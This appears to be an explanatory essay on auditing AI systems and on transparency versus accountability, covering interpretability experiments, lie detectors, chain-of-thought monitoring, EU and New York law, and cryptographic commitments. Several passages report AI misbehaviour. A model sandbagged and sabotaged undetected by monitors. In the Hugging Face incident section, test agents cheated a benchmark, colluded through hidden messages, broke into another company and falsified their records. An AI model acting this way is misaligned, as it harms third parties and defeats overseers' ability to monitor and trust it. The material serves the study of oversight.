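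Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation. An AI agent looks for an unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in several ways and counts how often the behaviour still occurs. Each investigation costs one or two dollars. This gave them many cases in which they knew whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour.

They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effect of an edit. In some trials it saw only the original conversation. In others it could also use one of three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder and two models that describe activations in plain English. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models they studied. Predictors from OpenAI and Google did no better, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings didn't help either.

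The tools usually showed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions included an explicit cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Planted behaviours are easier to spot because they often show up as an idea that isn't in the prompt. For example, if researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for a word that is active inside the model but that nobody has mentioned. Gemma's mistake, however, came from two ordinary names in the code, and it wasn't unusual for them to be active.

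This is a serious result for white-box auditing, but it has limits. Opus could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would have been close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Every behaviour in the test also had a cause that editing the prompt could expose. Auditors most need white-box tools when no such edit exists, for instance to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for those harder cases too.

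The result is more encouraging for auditors with black-box access, who can edit a prompt and count the replies. This version of the paired-case audit revealed causes that three tools for reading activations did not.

### How much access an audit needs

Companies often resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, so it matters whether auditors could manage with more data or computing power instead. To test this, Goyal and colleagues trained a neural network to carry out one audit task. They gave it access to the model's final answer alone, then to more exact output scores, then to one hidden layer after another, starting nearest the output. They also varied how many queries it could make (its data) and how many adjustable numbers it had (its computing power), and ran each combination 64 times.

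On some tasks, but not all, an auditor with little access and many queries did as well as one with more access and fewer queries. For those tasks, a company and an auditor could trade access for queries.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditing network |
| Detect answers that belong to another input | 1,500 small classifiers | More access |
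| Detect lies | Four large language models | One hidden layer |

In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor who can see the model's outputs can average them for each group, so he mainly needs enough of them. If the bank approves about half of all applicants and its auditor submits 50 from each group, his estimate of the gap will have a standard error of 10 percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, the standard error would be 1 point.

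The second task concerned a dishonest developer. Suppose the auditor submits an application that the bank's network would refuse, and the bank sends back the network's answer for a similar applicant whom it would approve. The auditor sees "approve", which looks normal. In the study, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. On the usual scale, where guessing gets 0.5, seeing the network's more exact score added 0.08 on average, seeing the last hidden layer added 0.06, and seeing the first hidden layer added another 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so its activations probably retain details of the other applicant that do not match the application the auditor sent.

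That brings the average to only about 0.69, so many manipulated answers went undetected even with full access to the activations. An auditor with the bank's weights could do much better by running the network herself and comparing the answers, provided the bank used the same network for its customers.

In the third task, the auditor had to recognise lies in the replies of four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models had followed instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the auditor received the question and the reply but not the instructions. With no hidden layers and 3,000 examples, the auditor scored 0.90. With one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. More hidden layers barely raised the score.

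These scores did not hold for other kinds of lie. With full access and the maximum amount of data, the auditor averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. When a model chose a wrong answer because the user had said he intended harm, the auditor scored 0.49 on one model and 0.47 on another, which is no better than guessing. Training on more examples often made it worse at detecting new kinds of lie, probably because it learned details specific to the original kind. A company could report a nearly perfect score for a lie detector that would miss most of the lies its customers care about.

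Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for auditors should specify access, data and computing power together, according to the purpose of the audit. Their evidence supports this for the three tasks they studied. However, two of those tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the auditor had no training data in any of the three. Access to training data may have mattered a great deal in the 2025 game.

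### Evidence from the wrong case

Internal evidence can also make an audit report look better supported than it is. For *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model write a report on each of 60 passages from laws and policies on AI, citing evidence. In some versions, the evidence consisted of notes on the passage itself. In others, it came from the activations of a second, small language model that had processed the passage, and included labelled features from a sparse autoencoder. As a control, Yoo also supplied internal evidence from a different passage without telling the model that wrote the reports.

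Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Reports based on internal evidence were about as correct as those based on notes (4.60 compared with 4.68), but they tied their claims to the passage less well (3.25 compared with 4.52). They also cited more than twice as many pieces of evidence, so a reader who judged quality by the number of citations would have preferred the weaker reports.

The control results were more worrying, because 39 of the 60 reports reached largely correct conclusions while relying heavily on evidence from the wrong passage. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence might be weak. The model cited 96 per cent of the sparse autoencoder's entries when they were irrelevant and 93 per cent when they were relevant. Broad labels such as "transparency" seem to fit almost any law on AI.

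The models were small, and Yoo did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. The passages also contained everything needed to write a good report, so internal evidence could add little. Combining it with the notes made reports slightly more useful, but the model still misused some of the evidence. The control would be worth copying in any audit that relies on internal evidence. If an auditor would write the same report with evidence from another case, the evidence does not support her conclusions. Adebayo and colleagues' test of saliency maps on randomised models used the same principle.

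Lee and colleagues argue more generally that a claim about a model's internals should be falsifiable, meaning some test could show it was wrong. They also want it to be reproducible and to predict what the model will do. They illustrate the problem with a program that translates English into Spanish. To translate "The doctor lost a stethoscope", the program has to make the doctor either a man or a woman, and it chooses a man. A researcher finds a unit that makes the program choose masculine words and is active whenever a sentence mentions a doctor. She concludes that the program assumes doctors are men.

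But if all the doctors in her sentences were men, the unit might represent "male" instead. She can test this with sentences about female doctors and male nurses. If the unit is active for the male nurses but not for the female doctors, her conclusion was wrong. Without such a test, she has only described a pattern in the sentences she chose.

Lee and colleagues used their own judgement to rate four families of methods against their three standards, and found that none clearly meets all of them. They consider probes reproducible, but they don't consider sparse autoencoders reproducible. Karvonen and colleagues' experiments come closer to what Lee and colleagues ask for, since each one tests a prediction that could be refuted by editing the prompt.

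### What written reasoning reveals

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Anyone who can read the language can follow it without a probe or an autoencoder. If a model writes that it will change a test because it cannot fix the code, a monitor (usually another AI model) can flag the plan before the model carries it out. OpenAI says such monitoring has helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour (Gizmodo, *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, 2026).

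On difficult tasks, the reasoning a model writes out is also part of its computation. The model uses its earlier steps to write the next ones, as a person uses notes in a long calculation, so the steps may have to contain much of the information it needs. On easier tasks, it can compute the answer in its activations and write almost anything beforehand.

A chain of thought may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B only when the hint is present, the hint influenced its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often gave plausible reasoning that never mentioned the cue that had changed their answer. Karvonen and colleagues also found examples of such misleading reasoning in ordinary prompts with no planted hints.

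Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. Both improved, but a different model trained on the same data predicted the answers equally well. So a model's account of its own behaviour may be no more accurate than that of another model trained to predict it, at least for models of that size.

In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers put their names to a paper that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without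 being detected, and could sometimes commit sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, OpenAI's detailed safety report on the model, as saying that the company's standard evaluations also showed a decrease in monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of the decrease as "substantial".

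OpenAI also counts how often Astra reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to emphasise that this count includes only reasoning that appears in the chain of thought. The revised card also states that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning in text that seemed to be about something else. It inferred that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also concluded that auditors need techniques that don't depend on the chain of thought. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested are not yet an adequate replacement.

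Written reasoning could become even less informative as companies change how they build models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) discusses Astra's reported use of a looped Transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and so can do more of its work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that their main worry, more than Astra itself, was that other companies would follow and take the technique further, until no one could read the steps of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard to ensure that chains of thought can be monitored.

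## Why disclosure alone does not produce accountability

Published code, open data and readable reasoning let people see more of a system, but do not oblige anyone to act on what they find. Transparency means making a system's workings, data or rules visible. Accountability means having to answer for the system's results to someone who can impose consequences. Campaigners and lawmakers often demand transparency hoping that accountability will follow.

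### Why people want to see the rules

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month. It refused because Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her, and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

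CK therefore had an explanation that contradicted the decision. She could not tell whether the firm had used wrong data, applied a different rule from the one it described, or sent her the wrong score. People cannot contest a reason they do not know, and a company that keeps its method secret can repeat a mistake for years before outsiders notice.

Disclosure also helps people who have no case of their own. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* explains that America's Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, with some exceptions, and that litigants have used it to obtain a computer model behind federal policy on greenhouse gases. ProPublica's audit of COMPAS also began with a public records request. But the Act doesn't directly cover private companies. One study found 157 uses of AI in federal agencies, and nearly half came from commercial vendors or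 partnerships with business. People therefore can't get many of the records that would let them judge those systems.

### Why seeing may not be enough

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability but calls it far from sufficient. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford describe ten limits of transparency, most of which concern power, understanding or harm.

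Someone may discover that a system treats her unfairly and have no power to change it. According to the *Index*, organisations often keep bad practices unless the public or the government pressures them. Disclosure can even weaken her position, because a company can claim that she had all the information and should have protected herself. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) warns that this burden is heaviest for people without technical training.

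A person may also see everything and understand little of it, like the engineer with the bank's 4,801 numbers. If she does work out the rule, it may already have changed. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that some learned systems update themselves after every decision, so any disclosure is immediately out of date.

Disclosure can do harm too, for instance by exposing private data. If a tax authority publishes the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats will avoid them. A company can also release so much material that nobody finds the important part, or choose measurements that make it look good. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) discusses "transparency washing", in which a show of openness distracts people from questions about corporate power.

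These objections vary in strength. Companies have an interest in claiming that customers would exploit a published rule, and the claim is weaker when the facts are hard to fake. Kroll and colleagues give the example of annual income, which people cannot easily alter. Ananny and Crawford also object to treating total secrecy and total openness as the only choices. A tax authority could show its fraud rules to a court or an inspector without publishing them. The objection about power is harder to answer, because further disclosure would not give CK any way to make the firm correct its mistake.

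### Public code that nobody reads

Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that disclosure achieves little without a critical audience, meaning people with the skill, time and motivation to find fault. Their fieldwork on models used in government and industry included the 2050 Calculator, a British model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that people contested the results less because the model was open. So publication had made the model more credible without leading to much extra checking.

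Finding qualified critics can be difficult. A developer of Pensim2, a British pensions model, told the researchers Kemper and Kolkman that he had no idea how his colleagues had derived some of its numbers. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed Pensim2, had the right expertise because it used the same type of model. But Kemper and Kolkman suggest that, for the same reason, the office was unlikely to question whether that type of model was a good choice.

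The Heartbleed bug was a fault in the public code of OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic between web servers and their visitors. In 2011 a programmer added a feature that lets a visitor's computer check that the connection still works. The computer sends a short message and states its length, and the server sends the message back. The server did not check that the stated length was correct. If an attacker sent one letter and claimed to have sent 64,000, the server returned the letter followed by about 64,000 characters from its own memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

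Nobody reported the bug until 2014. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, danah boyd (2016) stresses how favourable the conditions were for finding it. Hundreds of thousands of servers relied on the code, thousands of skilled people worked with it, many businesses wanted it to be secure, and everyone agreed on what it should do. People disagree far more about what makes a credit score fair than about whether a server should give away passwords.

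But people who use code do not necessarily review it, and OpenSSL had very little money to pay reviewers. Openness was useful once someone found the bug, because anyone could study it and check the repair. Heartbleed is good evidence for Kemper and Kolkman's claim about audiences, but not for keeping code secret, since nobody knows how many similar bugs survive in code that outsiders can't read.

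### What X's code revealed

In March 2023 Twitter, now called X, published much of the code that chooses posts for its users' main feed. For each candidate post, a neural network estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Twitter also published the weights, including these:

```
score =   0.5 × chance of a like
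       +  1   × chance of a repost
       + 13.5 × chance of a reply
       - 369  × chance of a report
       + other terms
```

Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a holiday photograph and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. With a like weighted at 0.5 and a reply at 13.5, the photograph gets 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 points from these two terms. A provocative opinion that she has a 2 per cent chance of liking and a 4 per cent chance of replying to gets 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.55 points, about three times as many. Outsiders could therefore see that the company valued a reply 27 times as much as a like, which is a policy choice that people can argue about without knowing anything about neural networks.

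Readers of Twitter's published code could not calculate the score of a real post, because the company withheld the trained network and the data behind it. They also couldn't confirm that Twitter was running the published code, or that it still used the published weights a month later. Readers found labels in the code for posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner, and by Democrats and Republicans. Twitter removed the labels and said it had used them only for statistics, but readers could not verify that from the published code alone.

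boyd had predicted part of this problem in 2016, when she argued that Facebook's code for choosing posts would mean little without users' data, which Facebook could not release without violating their privacy. The problem has since grown. The version of X's code published in January 2026 leaves most of the ranking to a learned model and has very few handwritten rules, so its readers have fewer policy choices to find.

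### The right to an explanation in European law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people like CK who are subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can request "meaningful information about the logic involved", rather than the code itself. The Court of Justice had already held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. In CK's case, the court had to decide what the information must contain.

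The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that people can't properly exercise their GDPR rights to express their view of an automated decision and contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, but a company cannot refuse to explain a system because it is complicated.

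The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could tell its loan applicant that it would have approved her if she had owed 800 on her card instead of 900. It could do the same with its neural network by changing the balance and running the network again, even if nobody could follow the calculation. It should not rely on LIME, whose approximation was wrong about her missed payment.

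Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court also ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance for every case. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This is one of the options between secrecy and publication that Ananny and Crawford wanted.

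Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right to an explanation, which covers different decisions:

| | GDPR, as the Court interprets it | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Fully automated, with legal or similarly serious effects | Based on a system's output, with such effects, even if a person makes the final choice |
| Systems | Any that use personal data | AI systems for most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring |
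| Explanation | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

The newer right, in Article 86, would help an applicant whom a loan officer refused after looking at the network's score. It would probably not help someone refused under the ten-line rule, because the Act is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. The applicant must also believe that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, and she can use Article 86 only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

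It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, with the first set now due on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, as originally planned. But it depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which are in the postponed chapter, so people may have to wait until December 2027 to use it.

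Under either law, a person may learn how a decision was made and still have no grounds to overturn it. If the bank correctly tells the applicant that her missed payment lowered her score by 50 points, she does not learn whether that is a fair penalty.

### New York's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, to publish a summary of the results and to tell candidates about the tools. The summary compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.75.

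Lucas Wright and colleagues report in *Null Compliance* (2024) that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A missing report might mean that the employer has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

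The city did little to find out whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints in two years, but candidates can hardly complain about a tool if nobody has told them it exists. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

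Full compliance would not have solved the problem either, because the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. But a rejected candidate might use that figure in a discrimination case, so an employer with a bad result may have more to fear from publishing it than from the fines, which start at no more than 500 dollars.

### Committing to a rule without revealing it

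Even if Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a clear rule, she also would not have known whether the firm had used it. Kroll and colleagues propose designing systems so that their owners can prove they followed the rule they had set, even if it stays secret. They call the goal procedural regularity, which means that the owner announced or fixed a rule beforehand and applied it consistently to everyone.

The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The bank takes the file that contains its rule, adds a long random number called the opening key, runs both through a public formula that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work out the rule from the string, or find a different rule and key that produce the same string.

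The opening key, a long random number, prevents guessing. If the bank committed only to its cut-off score, an outsider could try 600, 601, 602 and so on until the string matched. With the key added, there are far too many possibilities to try. If a court later demands the rule, the bank hands over the file and the key, and the court runs the formula again. If the result matches the published string, the bank has not changed the rule since committing to it.

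A commitment alone does not show that the bank applied the rule to a particular applicant. For that it needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A small example is possible with the five guests who quarrelled in a ring, and who therefore could not sit at two tables. The host now has three tables and a secret seating plan. She wants to convince Ben that it separates everyone who has quarrelled:

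1. She gives the tables the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in random order, writes down each guest's table number and seals it in an envelope with that guest's name on it.
2. Ben chooses one of the five quarrels.
3. She opens the envelopes of the two guests involved. If the numbers are the same, the plan is bad.
4. They repeat this many times, and she renumbers the tables at random each time.

Ben sees only two different random numbers, so he learns nothing about who sits with whom beyond what she claimed. If the plan put two quarrelling guests together, a random choice would expose it at least one time in five. The chance of a bad plan going undetected for 60 rounds is at most 0.8^60, or about 1 in 650,000.

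Cryptographers have shown how to turn any claim that has a quickly checkable certificate into a puzzle of this kind, with commitments instead of envelopes. One such claim is that a committed rule, applied to an applicant's committed data, gives a score of 605. The applicant could run a program to check the proof without learning the rule. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. Proving a score from a large learned system takes far more computing than proving one from the bank's ten lines.

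### A visa lottery that applicants could check

Kroll and colleagues use the example of the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department selects people who may apply to live and work in the country. Publishing the code would not reassure a losing entrant, because the program draws random numbers and picks different winners each time it runs. An official could rerun it until a friend won, and the final result would look like any other. If each entrant has a 1 per cent chance of winning, this would take about 100 runs on average.

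With commitments and proofs, the lottery could work as follows:

1. Before entries open, the department publishes its program and a commitment to a secret random number.
2. When entries close, it publishes a commitment to each entry and gives each entrant the key to her own, so she can check that it is on the list.
3. Officials then roll dice in public. The program combines the result with the secret number to make the draw.
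4. The department publishes the winning entries' numbers, with a zero-knowledge proof that the program selected them from the committed entries using the committed number and the dice.

The department can't rerun the draw to get a better result, because it has fixed its own number and cannot control the dice. Nobody outside can predict the winners from the dice alone, because the department's number is secret. Entrants' personal details also stay private.

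However, the proof would not guarantee a fair lottery. In 2011 the department told about 22,000 people that they had been selected, then cancelled the draw because a programming error had taken most of the winners from the first two days of the entry period. If the department had committed to that faulty program, it could have proved that it followed the program exactly. Someone would still have had to test the program or prove that it gave every entrant the same chance.

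A proof also cannot show that the data are true or the rule is good. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have committed to its algorithm and proved that it scored every patient in the same way, but the algorithm would still have predicted costs instead of health. Kroll and colleagues state that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy. They add that similar methods can prove some substantive properties, such as that a lender ignored race, but people first have to decide which properties they want.

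The Knight Institute essay objects that this account of accountability leaves too much to developers, who can satisfy it by showing that they followed their own rules, and gives the public no say in those rules. This criticism is fair if proofs replace public debate. But Kroll and colleagues also recommend using proofs alongside transparency, and a public body could debate its rule openly and then use a proof to show that it followed the rule it agreed on.

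### A standard, a forum and a remedy

Holding someone accountable for a decision requires a standard to judge it by. boyd argues that people often demand to see an algorithm before they have agreed on what it should achieve. ProPublica and Northpointe could not settle their dispute over COMPAS because no law or court had specified which measure of fairness COMPAS had to meet. Similarly, New York's law requires employers to publish a ratio but does not define which ratios are unacceptable.

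Accountability also requires a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that hears complaints and can demand evidence. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's system for sorting visa applications, argues that disclosures often suit auditors, regulators and technical experts but not the people affected. Those people may be left to build "folk theories" of how a system works from their own experience. A forum can require an answer about a particular case and examine secrets that the applicant may not see.

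Accountability also requires looking beyond individual complaints. As Kroll and colleagues point out, no one can detect discrimination from her own case, because detecting it requires comparing many people. A person who benefits from a mistake also has little reason to report it.

Finally, the forum needs a remedy it can enforce. CK won her case in an Austrian federal court in October 2019, and the judgment became final. Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcement accepted that the company had done enough. She had to go back to court, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. That court ruled more than five years after her first victory, and its ruling gave her a right to an explanation but not the phone contract.

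Suppose the loan applicant learns from her explanation that the bank recorded her card limit as 1,000, when it is actually 2,000. Her balance of 900 should not have cost her any points, and her correct score is 650. An ombudsman with adequate powers could order the bank to approve the loan and compensate her for the delay. The ombudsman could also make the bank find out how the error occurred and rescore everyone else whose limit it had recorded wrongly, including those who never asked why they were refused.

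## Independent auditors: access, funding and the power to act

An ombudsman investigating the bank would probably need an expert to examine its systems, and the loan applicant would have to take that expert's word. Most people are in the applicant's position with most systems. If the bank tells the applicant that an independent auditor found no fault, she should ask whether he saw enough to find one, whether he could have reported it without losing the bank's business, and what the bank would have had to do about it.

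### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

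They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, which made six days in total. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI already using them or only testing them?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
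5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would prevent another break-in.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and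 files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The reviewers also worked out why the agents attacked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flags. But they believed the scoring program would check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained improperly. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI had never set this up, so the calculated flags would have passed. Someone who saw only the break-in might have assumed the agents were after the answers.

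The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, which it had picked by simply searching for the message board's name. The reviewers then drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. On the third visit they also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that was directing many of the others.

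The reviewers could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. So the reviewers could not edit a prompt and count how often the behaviour recurred, as Karvonen and colleagues did in their experiments. They also had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves.

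Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the reviewers left most of the reading to copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident had also run on Sol. One of the reviewers' copies overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in some of its analysis. Agents had also falsified some of the evidence, altering the record of a command they had run or its result in at least 96 transcripts. The reviewers found only small, obvious trials of this technique, but they might have missed a more skilful forgery.

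OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except an outline of its scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. Readers can't check this, but they at least have METR's assurance. METR also disclosed in a footnote that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its main claims.

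The review is good evidence of what the agents did, but it is no evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem, which the reviewers were not allowed to examine. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

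METR had itself called for a broader investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the company's remedies dealt with the cause. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner, which is roughly what the six days at OpenAI achieved.

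### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The July attack was a strong argument for embedding evaluators, because it took place during a test inside OpenAI and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. An audit just before release would never have covered that model. Shortly after the attack, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release was no longer the important barrier to harm.

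Auditors who spend time inside a company can also find faults that outsiders would probably miss. In 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and discovered several new weaknesses.

CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic would bring in staff for independent evaluation from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and pay Accenture directly. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund such work and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It has also announced that it is giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

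METR does not accept payment for assessing companies' risks, but it does accept free use of their models. In its six days at OpenAI it used about $400,000 worth, equal to 3 per cent of the contributions it received in 2024. In August METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, which makes it easier to refuse fees. But it still needs the companies' cooperation, because only they can give it access.

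OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what each will examine:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment (whether models do as they should) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
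| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
| Goodfire | What models compute internally during training |

Apollo's terms are more specific about publication than METR's were in August. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Apollo's summary of them. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

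These terms would make it harder for OpenAI to hide a bad result. But Mowshowitz describes Altman's September pledge as a promise to match the employee-level access that Anthropic had offered, and argues that the agreements fall short of it. OpenAI is giving evaluators only some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the evaluation. It calls this a first phase and expects more embedded work later.

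Companies have good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as instructions for getting round a safeguard. An investor writing in Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, and that the published report record any serious disagreement. This seems better than leaving the decision to the company, whose reputation is at stake, or to an evaluator who may not know what an attacker could use.

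### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face review, and Balesni said he had also worked on the investigation.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement by OpenAI's research leaders. They said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in public. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, but did not specify what the researchers had done. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation,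 according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

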